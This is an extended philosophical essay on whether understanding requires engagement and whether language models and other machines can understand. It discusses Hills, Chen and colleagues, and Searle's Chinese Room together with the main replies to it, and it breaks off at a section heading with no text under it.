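# Does understanding require engagement, and can machines meet the condition?

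## The claim that understanding requires engagement

Understanding is the grasp of what something means, why it is so, or how it fits together. Philosophers usually distinguish it from knowledge of single facts. A person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, while knowing very little about what rain is or when it will stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several historians of ancient philosophy think that the Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", because for Aristotle a person had it only if she also grasped the cause of the thing she knew.

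Many philosophers hold that information about a thing is never enough for understanding it, and that one must also have dealings with the thing or have something at stake in it. People now often use this claim to deny that computer programs understand anything, especially language models, the neural networks that learn by predicting text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. But those who make the claim disagree about which dealings count, and it is not obvious that the claim is true even of human beings.

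### What a well-read person lacks

Suppose a woman has read everything written about swimming, grief and Lisbon, but she has never swum, nobody close to her has died, and she has never left Canada. She answers questions about these subjects better than most swimmers, mourners and residents of Lisbon would. If understanding requires engagement, she still lacks some understanding of all three.

The well-read woman can explain buoyancy and the timing of each breath, but she lacks the skill of swimming and would probably sink. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in 1962 that a man may swim well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps afloat. It is less clear that the woman lacks *understanding*, since she understands why a body floats better than Polanyi's swimmer does. She fails to understand swimming only if "understanding swimming" includes being able to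 swim, and that is partly a decision about how to use the phrase.

Lisbon is a harder case. A good map lets someone grasp how the streets and landmarks are arranged. In a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from John Greco, the map is the vehicle of understanding and the city is its object. With enough maps, photographs and memoirs, the woman might understand Lisbon rather well, but she would still miss things nobody wrote down, and she would have to work out routes that a resident simply walks. Someone who doubts the need for engagement will reply that she only lacks more information, which a long enough book would contain.

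Grief is the strongest case for the claim that understanding requires engagement. It seems plausible that to understand someone who is grieving, one has to put oneself in that person's place, which takes some experience of what grief is like. Chen, Grimm and colleagues make this point in their review *Machine understanding* (2026), alongside a remark by the philosopher Stephen Turner about a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter lacks the experience of love, not that she doesn't know the word. McSweeney, in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, calls what such people are missing "phenomenal understanding". Her example is Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment has lived in a black and white laboratory and then sees a red rose. On McSweeney's view, Mary now grasps redness for the first time, even if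 she has learned no new fact.

So an argument that is persuasive about grief may not be persuasive at all about Lisbon. People arguing about machines often switch from one kind of case to the other without saying so.

### Languages, reasons and persons

Part of the difficulty is that "understand" has several meanings. In *Types of understanding*, Baumberger distinguishes understanding that something is the case, understanding why it is the case, and understanding a whole subject matter. For the dispute about machines, classifying understanding by what a person is trying to understand is more useful.

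Understanding a language means knowing what its expressions mean, and the ordinary test is whether someone can use them properly in varied situations. Understanding why something is so means grasping what it depends on. The philosopher James Woodward proposed a good test of this, which is whether a person can say what would have happened if things had been different. A woman who understands why her house burned down can tell you that sound wiring would have saved it and a ban on smoking indoors would not have.

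Understanding people seems to require a different kind of engagement, because people act for reasons, and reasons can be good or bad. O'Brien, in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, argues that readers of Svetlana Alexievich's literary non-fiction gain a specific kind of understanding of the people in it only if they evaluate those people's reasons and actions. This engagement requires readers to judge whether what those people did made sense, but not to meet them.

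### Grasping as an ability

Philosophers often describe understanding as "grasping" or "seeing" connections. For this report, the most useful account of what these metaphors mean is in Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016). Hills observes that someone can accept on another person's word that giving to charity is right because we have a duty to help people in great need, yet have only a vague sense of how the reason relates to the conclusion. That person lacks "cognitive control", a set of abilities to work with the relation between a conclusion and the reason for it. Someone who has it can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason and find the reason when given the conclusion. She can also do this for similar but not identical cases, which she could not do just by memorising the sentence.

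Other philosophers reach similar views by considering science and craft. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can anticipate which parts a change will affect. Stephen Grimm describes this in terms of maps of dependence. Suppose Z influences S, and S influences X. Grasping the map requires being able to imagine a change in Z and follow its effect through S to X. Believing that these influences exist is not enough, because the variables can take many values.

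The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two well-known objections. Emily Sullivan replies that plain knowledge also requires abilities, since I know that a traffic light is red only if I would also have got the colour right had it been green. Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists already use them whenever they test one explanation against another. Kunihisa Morita thinks Sullivan confuses the abilities a person must use in order to know something with the abilities Hills has in mind, which a person acquires in coming to understand it. That seems right as a defence of Hills. In any case, Sullivan and Khalifa are disputing the idea that understanding is something *over and above* knowledge, and their being right would not count against a machine that had the abilities.

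The ability view also explains why understanding is hard to hand over. I can give you the time of the next train by telling you, but a teacher who explains diabetes cannot be sure that the class will see what she sees, and on Hills's account that is because abilities in general do not pass from one person to another by telling. (There are easy exceptions. If you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you understand at once, because you already know how traffic works.)

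Hills requires activity of a kind, but everything on her list is inference or explanation, which one can do in conversation or on paper. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, therefore apply her account directly to language models. They ask whether a model still succeeds when a problem changes but its structure stays the same, and whether its success extends to relevantly new cases. Anyone who thinks that understanding also requires contact, risk or membership needs a further argument.

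### The common form of the arguments

Two terms help to sort these further arguments. *Engagement* is active dealing with a thing, a practice or a person, as opposed to receiving data about it. *Implication* is a person's involvement in what they understand, so that it matters to them, binds them or changes them. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. A tourist engages with Lisbon but can leave whenever he likes. A defendant may take no part in the jury's deliberation, but he is implicated in it because his life depends on the verdict.

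Nearly every argument from engagement or implication to a verdict about machines has the same shape:

1. To understand X, one must stand in relation E to X.
2. This machine does not stand in relation E to X.
3. So this machine does not understand X.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to challenge the premises. She can attack the first by finding a human who understands X without E, or the second by showing that the machine stands in E to X. She can also accept both but object that the first uses "understand" in a special sense, which the audience forgets by the time it reaches the conclusion.

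The philosophers who defend arguments of this shape have filled in E in quite different ways:

- Connection: something ties the machine's words or internal states to the things they are about.
- Action: the machine has acted on those things and met the results.
- Mattering: it makes a difference to the machine how things turn out.
- Life: the machine has a body that it must keep going and can lose.
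- Shared practice: the machine belongs to a community whose members hold one another to standards.
- Change: what the machine understands alters it, in the way that grief alters a mourner.

Several of these began as answers to the Chinese Room, or have since been used to answer it. The Chinese Room is John Searle's story of a man who uses a rulebook to produce good Chinese replies without knowing any Chinese. If the man does not understand, he must lack something that understanding requires. According to E, he lacks engagement.

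### What kind of condition it is

"One must" in the first premise can be read in three ways, and the difference matters a good deal for machines. On a *constitutive* reading, E is part of what understanding is, so a system without E does not understand, whatever else it can do. On a *developmental* reading, E is how one comes to understand, as practice is how one learns to play the violin. On an *evidential* reading, E is how other people recognise understanding.

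Suppose that nobody can form an adequate idea of love without having been in love. The understanding might still consist of the resulting idea, with the experience as its cause. Chen and colleagues think this is the more plausible role for experience. If they are right, a system needs the experience only if no other route leads to the same idea. Nobody knows of another route for human beings, which is decent evidence that humans have none. This is weaker evidence about a system that learns differently, and whose finished state an engineer can copy onto a second computer that has never been trained.

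One can resist this by insisting that how someone came to grasp a subject is part of understanding it. Epistemologists have debated this point without machines in mind. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns a history book full of errors about the Comanche into a set of truths. He holds that this reader could come to understand the subject, provided that she fits the pieces together well and in accord with her evidence. Duncan Pritchard and others do not find this credible, because they think one must acquire one's grasp of a subject in the right way. The dispute is not settled, and anyone who argues that a machine lacks understanding because of its history has taken Pritchard's side or a position close to it.

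The evidential reading is the weakest of the three and probably the easiest to defend. When a human expert explains why a solution works, we assume she grasps the underlying causes. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises the worry that an equally fluent explanation from a language model may not be evidence of the same grasp. Queloz and Beckmann attribute the difference to the way capacities are related. In people, the capacities to explain, predict, diagnose and reason about what might have been tend to occur together, so one is a fair sign of the rest. In a language model, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a single answer, and the model can have some of these capacities without the others. A history of practical engagement might then be better evidence of understanding than talk. But understanding can be present without that evidence, so on this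 reading the argument supports only the conclusion that we cannot tell whether a machine understands.

Polanyi's claim is the boldest in scope. According to *Personal Knowing, Tacit Knowledge, and Skillful Performance*, a handbook chapter on his work, he held that the knower participates in *all* acts of understanding, even in the use of a map, and he called this "participation through indwelling". Most examples that people find convincing are narrower: love, grief, skills, other people's lives. It is hard to say what having a stake in the prime numbers would be. A defender can keep the universal claim by weakening E so much that following a proof attentively counts as participating in it, but then it is no longer obvious that a machine fails to meet the condition.

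### Asking who understands what, and by which standard

To keep such questions apart, Chen and colleagues begin *Machine understanding* by replacing "Do machines understand?" with "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target. Both must be specified. S may be a type of system (such as language models), a particular trained model, that model aided by tools or a person's prompts, or the model and the person as a unit. T may be English syntax, the meanings of English words, or a patient named Alex.

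Deciding which of two programs understands more requires choosing a standard. The main example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and ignores air friction. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. A scientist who thinks understanding consists of performance on the test will say that LOOK-UP understands falling better. A scientist who cares about what the program contains will choose EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance and the table does not. EQUATION can also perform better on a fairer test. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, it returns about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing if its table has entries only for whole seconds.

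Chen and colleagues call these standards *ability-based* and *model-based*. One can add to either standard a requirement about history, which they call *etiological*, or about felt experience, which they call *phenomenological*. To support the requirement about history, they describe an AI therapist that has come to know its patient Alex over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the therapist in exactly the same state. If we still want to say that the therapist understands Alex and not Alex B., only its history can account for the difference.

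Of the conditions listed above, connection clearly fits this scheme as a requirement about history, and so does action on its developmental reading. Mattering, life and membership fit less well. A system could perhaps have something to lose without feeling anything, and being subject to a community's rules is neither an inner model nor an experience. The scheme therefore covers less than the philosophers of engagement want, though it requires them to specify which S and T they mean.

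It also allows for degrees. A system that receives images as well as words has more links to strawberries, and more direct ones, than a system that receives only words, and on an etiological view it plausibly understands strawberries better. The well-read woman surely understands something about grief. If E comes in degrees, the argument can in many cases show at most that a machine understands less than it would with more of E.

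### Five kinds of machine

In the second premise, "the machine" refers to systems that differ in exactly the respects at issue, so some may meet a condition that others fail.

The simplest case is a *text-only model*. Engineers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns a sequence of tokens into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program repeatedly compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. If the text reads "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7;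 at 0.01 it is about 4.6. To write, the trained network picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its only connection to things such as water, grief and Lisbon is through what people have written about them.

A *chat model* starts as a text-only model and is then trained further on feedback. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The training program uses this prediction as a reward and adjusts the chat model so that answers with high scores become more likely. For mathematics or computer code, an automatic check of the result can supply the reward instead. A chat model has therefore produced answers and had them judged, which the text-only model never did. After training, though, its parameters normally stay fixed, so a user's annoyance does not change them. Models that write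 out long chains of reasoning before they answer also belong in this category. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that they still run the same loop of next-token prediction.

A *tool-using agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it act. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues call this program the harness. The harness passes the model's commands to a web browser or a code interpreter, feeds the results back as new input, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. The model can now try something and, if it fails, try something else. It usually does so without any change to its parameters, because its input includes a record of the failure. The choice of S also starts to matter here. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against confusing the bare model with the product that people use,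 which includes tools and memory.

A *robot run by a learned model* takes in camera images and other sensor readings and produces movements. Its mistakes have physical results, such as dropping a cup it is carrying to a table. If it has learned by practice, the things it handles have shaped it directly. But it usually has no need of its own to get the cup to the table, since someone else pays for the electricity and replaces the gripper when it breaks.

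A *self-maintaining machine* would have to find its own energy and repair its own parts, and it would cease to exist if it did either badly for long. Every bacterium does this. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low does a small part of it, but its makers chose the threshold and its owner must replace its parts. For now, fully self-maintaining machines are mostly hypothetical examples in philosophers' arguments.

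## Syntax, meaning and the Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers "no", although the story never says so. It can do this because its programmers gave it a "script", a stored outline of what normally happens in restaurants.

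Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied that it understood nothing, just as a car or an adding machine understands nothing. He was arguing against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind and that the program explains how human minds work. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

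### The man with the rulebook

Searle imagines himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese characters, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules are formal, meaning that they identify characters only by their shapes. A third batch comes with further rules about which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the characters he hands back "answers". They also give him stories in English, which he understands, and he answers questions about them.

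Suppose that the rules become so good, and Searle so quick at following them, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program does what he does with the characters and has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly like this:

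1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby understanding Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle uses "understanding" to mean only having mental states that are about something, whether or not they are true. This is much less than the grasp of reasons that Hills describes. But a system without such states could not grasp reasons either, because it would have no thoughts about houses or wiring to connect.

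Others had put people in the machine's place before Searle. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. If a man follows Turing's instructions and wins, it is not absurd to say that something in the room played good chess, whatever the man was thinking about. Searle's argument depends on understanding being different from chess in this respect.

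Searle thinks a computer simulation of understanding obviously wouldn't understand anything, just as a simulation of a rainstorm wouldn't leave us drenched. But a simulated calculation of 2 plus 2 does arrive at 4, and it is hard to say what a real calculation would add. Searle answers that the machine has no idea that "4" means 4, but this assumes that computers have no grasp of meaning, which is the point in dispute.

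### Whether the man's ignorance matters

Most critics concede that the man does not understand Chinese but deny that this matters. He is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. According to the *systems reply*, the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still would not know which character means "hamburger". Searle thinks that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing that is merely a part of him could.

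That last step is weak, because a part of a person can do what the person can't. Jack Copeland's counterexample, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve one if asked. Searle considers a version of this on which the man has two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that they are not remotely alike, since the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But this describes how the characters look to the English-speaking man, and the critics are asking whether anything else in him understands them. They can fairly accuse Searle of begging the question, as he accuses them.

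David Cole developed the critics' argument further. If people outside the room ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not describe Searle's height or his breakfast. His memories and opinions play no part in producing them, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, whose beliefs come from the program and its database. One program might even support a Chinese speaker and a Korean speaker who each deny knowing the other's language. According to this *virtual mind reply*, a running program may create a mind distinct from both the operator and the machine, so asking the operator what he understands does not show whether that mind understands Chinese.

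Searle finds all this absurd. If the right input, output and intervening program were enough for understanding, he says, one could describe the stomach as processing information and credit it with understanding too. This is a good objection to anyone who finds minds wherever there is information processing, but a weaker one to someone who requires a program that can hold an unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which no stomach can do. Roger Penrose objects that a disembodied understanding that leaves the operator's own consciousness untouched is very implausible. Cole distrusts that reaction. He imagines that his neurons are each conscious and that they find it incredible that their joint activity could produce somebody who understands English, even though it does.

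I don't think any of this is a reason to believe that the program produces understanding. But Searle promised a refutation, and showing that one component, even a conscious one, doesn't understand is not enough for one.

### Simulated brains and other minds

Other critics imagine a different program, one that simulates, synapse by synapse, the brain of a native Chinese speaker reading a story. According to the *brain simulator reply*, anyone who denies that a machine running this program understands must also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

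Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, since the doctrine's appeal was that it could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the machine with an elaborate set of water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Neither the man nor the pipes understand anything. Searle says the simulation reproduces the pattern of the neurons' firing but not the brain's "causal powers", meaning whatever it is about brains that produces mental states.

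The best reply is the argument from gradual replacement. Zenon Pylyshyn, commenting on Searle's article when it appeared, imagined surgeons replacing a speaker's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She would go on talking exactly as before, but if the chips lack the right causal powers, at some point she would stop meaning anything by what she said, and neither she nor anyone else would notice. Searle can accept this consequence, but it is uncomfortable, and it shows how much he needs an account of which powers matter, which he doesn't have. He calls it an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But we can test for photosynthesis by checking for sugar, and Searle doesn't tell us what to check for in a silicon brain that already talks, plans and answers questions.

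Searle accepts that a machine can have a mind, since he considers brains to be machines. He also allows that Martians with quite different chemistry might have minds. When critics say that future engineers may build devices with whatever causal powers turn out to be necessary, he objects only that this is no longer strong AI.

The *other minds reply* is that we judge whether people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. This seems right, but he also owes some account of the evidence, which he gives when he discusses dogs. We credit dogs with mental states, he says, because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us. He also admits that we would find it irresistible to credit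 a robot with mental states if it behaved like a human being and we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) sides with Turing, who thought it more useful to ask how we would treat such a machine than what intelligence really is. That is sensible advice about a practical question, but it doesn't settle whether Searle is right.

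### The argument from axioms

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, stated his case in a form that relies less on the man:

- Axiom 1: Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
- Axiom 2: Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- Axiom 3: Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
- Conclusion: Programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

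Syntax here is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Searle then adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and concludes that any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. He compares such a system to an electric engine that has to match a petrol engine's power but can work in a different way.

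The claim that minds have contents is the least controversial of the three axioms in the main argument. A thought can be about last year's election, for example, and philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. Searle grants that computers appear to have intentionality, but thinks it exists only in the minds of their programmers and users. This is usually called *derived* intentionality. A shopping list is about eggs because somebody uses it that way, whereas a wish for eggs is about eggs without anyone having to interpret it, so its intentionality is *original*.

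Daniel Dennett has long rejected this contrast, arguing that natural selection gave our states their functions, so our intentionality is derived too. One can accept his account of evolution and keep most of the contrast, because natural selection does not interpret anything, and I would still want eggs if everyone who could interpret that wish disappeared. But if a history without an interpreter can give states their content, it is harder to rule out that a machine's history could too.

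Searle uses a variation on the Chinese Room to argue that computers have only derived intentionality. The man in the room gets bored with characters that mean nothing to him and decides to treat them as chess moves. A woman looking through the window treats them as predictions about the stock market. Searle says there is no limit to such interpretations, so the symbols have no meaning of their own. Such readings are easy to sustain for three or four characters, but over a long exchange the man's chess games would soon be full of illegal moves unless he kept changing his code, while the Chinese reading would go on making sense. This is evidence that the program's structure favours the Chinese reading, though it doesn't prove that the reading is intrinsic to the system.

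The Chinese Room argument depends mainly on the claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which Searle calls a "simple logical truth" in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* The two words certainly mean different things, but so do "light" and "electromagnetic radiation", even though light is electromagnetic radiation. Paul and Patricia Churchland used that comparison against him. Someone who waved a magnet in a dark room and saw nothing might wrongly conclude that light can't be electromagnetic. Perhaps, in the same way, sufficiently rich symbol manipulation constitutes meaning.

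Searle replies that the cases are not analogous. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that science can investigate, whereas formal symbols, considered as symbols, have no powers except to bring about the next step of the program, so there is nothing further to discover about 0s and 1s. I think this is his best answer because it moves the dispute away from definitions. The reply depends on what we take a program to be.

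### A running program and a written one

Programs are formal in the way recipes are, since one can write either down without mentioning a particular chip or kitchen. Strong AI's claim is about a machine that *runs* the program, not a printed copy, which nobody thinks understands Chinese. In a machine running the program, physical states cause other physical states.

David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This argument obviously fails, because baking is a physical process even though the recipe is formal.

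Searle anticipates this and offers a dilemma. Symbols have no causal powers when considered abstractly. They do when considered as hardware, and his own computers hum and give off heat, but the physics of the hardware produces these effects. Strong AI holds that the hardware is irrelevant, because the same program could run on beer cans and windmills.

Searle's dilemma leaves out the position most of his opponents hold. It matters little whether a key is brass or steel, but it must have the right shape, and that shape acts physically on the lock. Similarly, a program specifies a pattern of causes that many materials can realise. Beer cans could run the program only if they physically pushed one another in that pattern. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, think such a pattern is also what matters about brains. Searle may be right that they are mistaken, but he doesn't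 show this by calling the program formal.

Chalmers's cake parody also partly supports Searle, because faithfully following the recipe with sand instead of flour would not produce a cake. The parody exposes a gap in Searle's argument but does not show that the right causal pattern is enough for meaning.

Searle later went further, claiming that a computer runs a program only because people can interpret its physical operations in that way, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. On this view, explaining the mind by a program in the brain would require another mind to do the interpreting. But the same passage says that computers are constructed so that people can interpret them. This matters because if running a program were purely a matter of interpretation, even a brick could serve as a computer.

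### How much syntax could do

William Rapaport rejects the third axiom outright. In articles going back to the 1980s he has defended a view he calls *syntactic semantics*, which has roughly these steps:

1. Meaning is ordinarily a relation between two domains, such as words and the things they stand for.
2. A person can use only what gets into her head. Seeing and tasting a hamburger leaves internal states, just as hearing the word does.
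3. So when she connects the word with the thing, she connects one set of internal states with another.
4. Both sets belong to a single system, and relations among the elements of one system are syntactic.
5. So the semantics she actually uses is the syntax of a larger system.

This might seem only to postpone the problem, since she must understand the second set of states somehow. Rapaport answers that we understand one domain through another until we reach one that we understand in its own terms, by getting used to how its parts relate. His favourite example is Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned that the finger-spelled word "water" named the cool liquid running over her hand. In his account, she connected internal representations of the word with those of the water.

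I find steps 2 and 3 persuasive, and they count against the view that the brain deals directly with meanings. Step 4 is more doubtful. Searle limits syntax to what one can specify by the shapes of symbols, while Rapaport uses the word for any relations among internal states, including states that water caused. What those states are about may depend on their causes, even if the brain has access only to the states. Keller also had her hand under the pump, whereas the man in the room receives only more characters. Her example therefore supports understanding in a machine with senses more strongly than in one that has only text.

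More broadly, Rapaport places the burden of proof on those who doubt that AI can fully succeed. He says AI has already succeeded in part and will fall short of complete success only if someone can show that an essential part of cognition is not computable. He sees no generally accepted argument that shows this, though he allows that conscious experience may be an exception. Still, he thinks present language models may well not be intelligent.

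### The robot, and why Searle is a poor ally for engagement

The Chinese Room can be read as an argument for engagement, since the man has only ever shuffled the word for hamburger and has never used it to order one. According to the *robot reply*, which starts from this thought, a computer could attach meanings to its symbols if it were put in a robot with a camera and working arms and legs and learned by seeing and doing, as a child does.

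Searle welcomes the admission that manipulating symbols is not enough, but he still rejects the reply. He imagines the man inside the robot, following the same kind of rules as before. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but he doesn't know this. Searle concludes that the robot has no mental states and just moves about as a result of its wiring and program.

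Searle's opponents can again reply that he is asking whether the man understands when he should be asking whether the robot does. Margaret Boden calls it a category mistake to ask whether a robot's brain understands, because people understand things and their brains only enable them to. Another reply, specific to the robot, draws on *externalist* theories of meaning. On these theories, what a word refers to depends partly on what in the world causes people to use it, and speakers can be ignorant of those causes. If so, the man's ignorance of the camera doesn't settle whether the robot's symbols refer to what it sees. But a defender of the robot also needs the systems reply, because the man inside will never understand Chinese, however good the camera is.

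Searle holds that certain brain processes are *sufficient* for intentionality. If he is right, a brain in the right state has thoughts about things even if it has never acted on them, which a constitutive engagement condition rules out. So Searle rejects the first premise of the arguments from action and connection, at least for intentionality in general, and requires something inside the head instead.

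The Chinese Room is neutral on whether understanding requires engagement. The man already has a living body, people he cares about and a community whose language he speaks, yet he doesn't understand Chinese. An engagement theorist will reply that he has the wrong engagements, because he has never used the characters to deal with the things they stand for. But if he were given a Chinese–English dictionary, he could gradually come to understand the stories without any further contact with the things they describe. He lacked a link from the characters to meanings he already had. The thought experiment doesn't explain how symbols could get meaning in the first place, which is known as the symbol grounding problem.

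Most defenders of engagement think the robot reply was on the right track but required too little. A camera and arms connect the robot to the world and perhaps let it act, but they don't make it matter to the robot whether it finds the hamburger. John Haugeland, for one, came to think computers were missing this kind of concern.

### Meaning and conscious experience

Another explanation of the man's failure is that he has no conscious experience of what the characters mean. When he reads Chinese, he lacks the feeling of comprehension he has when he reads English.

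Searle's focus shifted toward consciousness over time. The 1980 article mentions it only in passing, remarking that another chemistry might produce "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it". By 1990 Searle was asking whether machines could have conscious thoughts, and in 2010 he described the argument as having shown that a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this shift.

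Searle did give a separate reason for connecting the two. A person can think of the same stuff as water or as H₂O, and these are different thoughts. He argues that only how things seem to her from the inside determines which thought she has, and that no facts about her behaviour or neurons do. He concludes that unconscious states are about something only if they could in principle become conscious. But behaviour does seem to distinguish the two thoughts. Someone who thinks of the stuff as H₂O will infer that it contains hydrogen, while someone who thinks of it only as water may not.

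*Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* (Masi, 2024) defends a version of the view in light of recent systems. Masi distinguishes *operational* competence with meanings from *intrinsic* understanding. He allows that cameras, bodies, human feedback and internal models of the world may all improve operational competence, but argues that none of them explains why a symbol should mean something *to* a subject. He thinks a system plausibly needs experience for that. His illustration is the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces. He argues that because the meaning changes while the ink stays the same, the meaning must come from a mind.

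The drawing shows that a pattern needs an interpreter, but not that the interpreter has to be conscious. A program could also switch between two readings of an ambiguous figure and draw different conclusions from each. Masi will say that this is only operational competence. The disagreement is then over whether there is any further kind of meaning, which the drawing can't settle.

*Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness? (2022)* discusses a cubist still life by Picasso. At first, most viewers see only grey and brown marks. When someone outlines the lemon, the key and the glasses, they see a table with objects on it, often with a sudden feeling of relief. Earlier experiments found that people trained on a few such paintings recognise more objects, more quickly, in new ones. The article proposes that consciousness helps to explain why people do such things well. This is possible,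 but these viewers had the training and the experience together, so their improvement doesn't show which was responsible. The article also mentions that some understanding comes from step-by-step analysis, without any flash of insight. It defines "machine understanding" as human-like understanding in a mechanical body, so if consciousness is part of human understanding, machine understanding requires it by definition.

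A simpler reason for doubt is that people can feel they understand something when they are completely confused, as students sometimes discover in exams. Another is that the man in the room is conscious but doesn't understand Chinese, so consciousness is not sufficient for understanding it. Consciousness might still be necessary. Nobody has shown that it isn't, and defenders of the view can point out that every clear case of understanding we know of belongs to a conscious creature. If they are right, engagement is not enough either, because a robot could have a body, a stake in what happens and a place in a community without being conscious, and would then mean nothing by its words.

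### Whether learned networks escape

Searle wrote about programs whose rules people had written by hand. Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models differ enough from those programs to defeat Searle's argument. He sets consciousness aside because we can't tell whether a machine has it, and proposes that understanding means using information-processing structures comparable in function to those critical to understanding in human brains.

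His main evidence is what he calls semantic space. If we plot animals on a graph with lethality on one axis and speed on the other, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, which reflects its greater similarity to the scorpion in these respects. A language model represents words by positions in a space with thousands of dimensions, where "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". The network learns these positions during training instead of getting them from a programmer. Wright says Searle's rulebook has only rules for turning one string of shapes into another, and nothing like this space. He concludes that it is no longer true that computers have syntax but no semantics.

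Searle had already answered an earlier form of this argument. When the Churchlands appealed to neural networks, he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in the network. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese. He added that one man can carry out, step by step, any computation that a network carries out in parallel. This includes a language model's computation. With a printout of the trained model's parameters and enough time, the man could calculate the next Chinese character by hand. His rulebook would then contain the semantic map, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

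I think Wright's best reply is that the map is in the room whether or not the man can read it. This is the systems reply again, improved because Searle's critic can now point to a structure that might carry the meaning, rather than just to the system as a whole. But it offers no new way to escape Searle's argument. Wright's graph is also easier to interpret than a real one, since he labelled its axes "lethality" and "speed" himself. Searle would say that those labels supply the meaning.

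Wright also anticipates the objection that a map of words relative to one another may never connect to actual apples. He responds that newer models accept images, so someone can point a phone at an apple and get the answer "an apple". Such a model, he writes, "would know an apple if it met one on the street". But this is the robot reply again, without the robot's ability to move around. In Searle's answer to that reply, the man in the room was already receiving symbols from a television camera. Anyone who found that answer convincing in 1980 has no reason to change their mind because models can now receive images from a phone.

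So Searle's argument applies to learned networks, but with the same weaknesses. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that running a program is not *by itself* enough for understanding. Text that people wrote about apples shaped a trained network's parameters, and that history is not part of the program the man follows. As early as 1958, Peter Winch denied that a firm grasp of the statistics of Chinese words amounts to understanding Chinese. Whether he was right about networks depends on what they learn from those statistics, which we can't find out by imagining a man doing their calculations with a pencil.

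## Pattern detection and what it can contain

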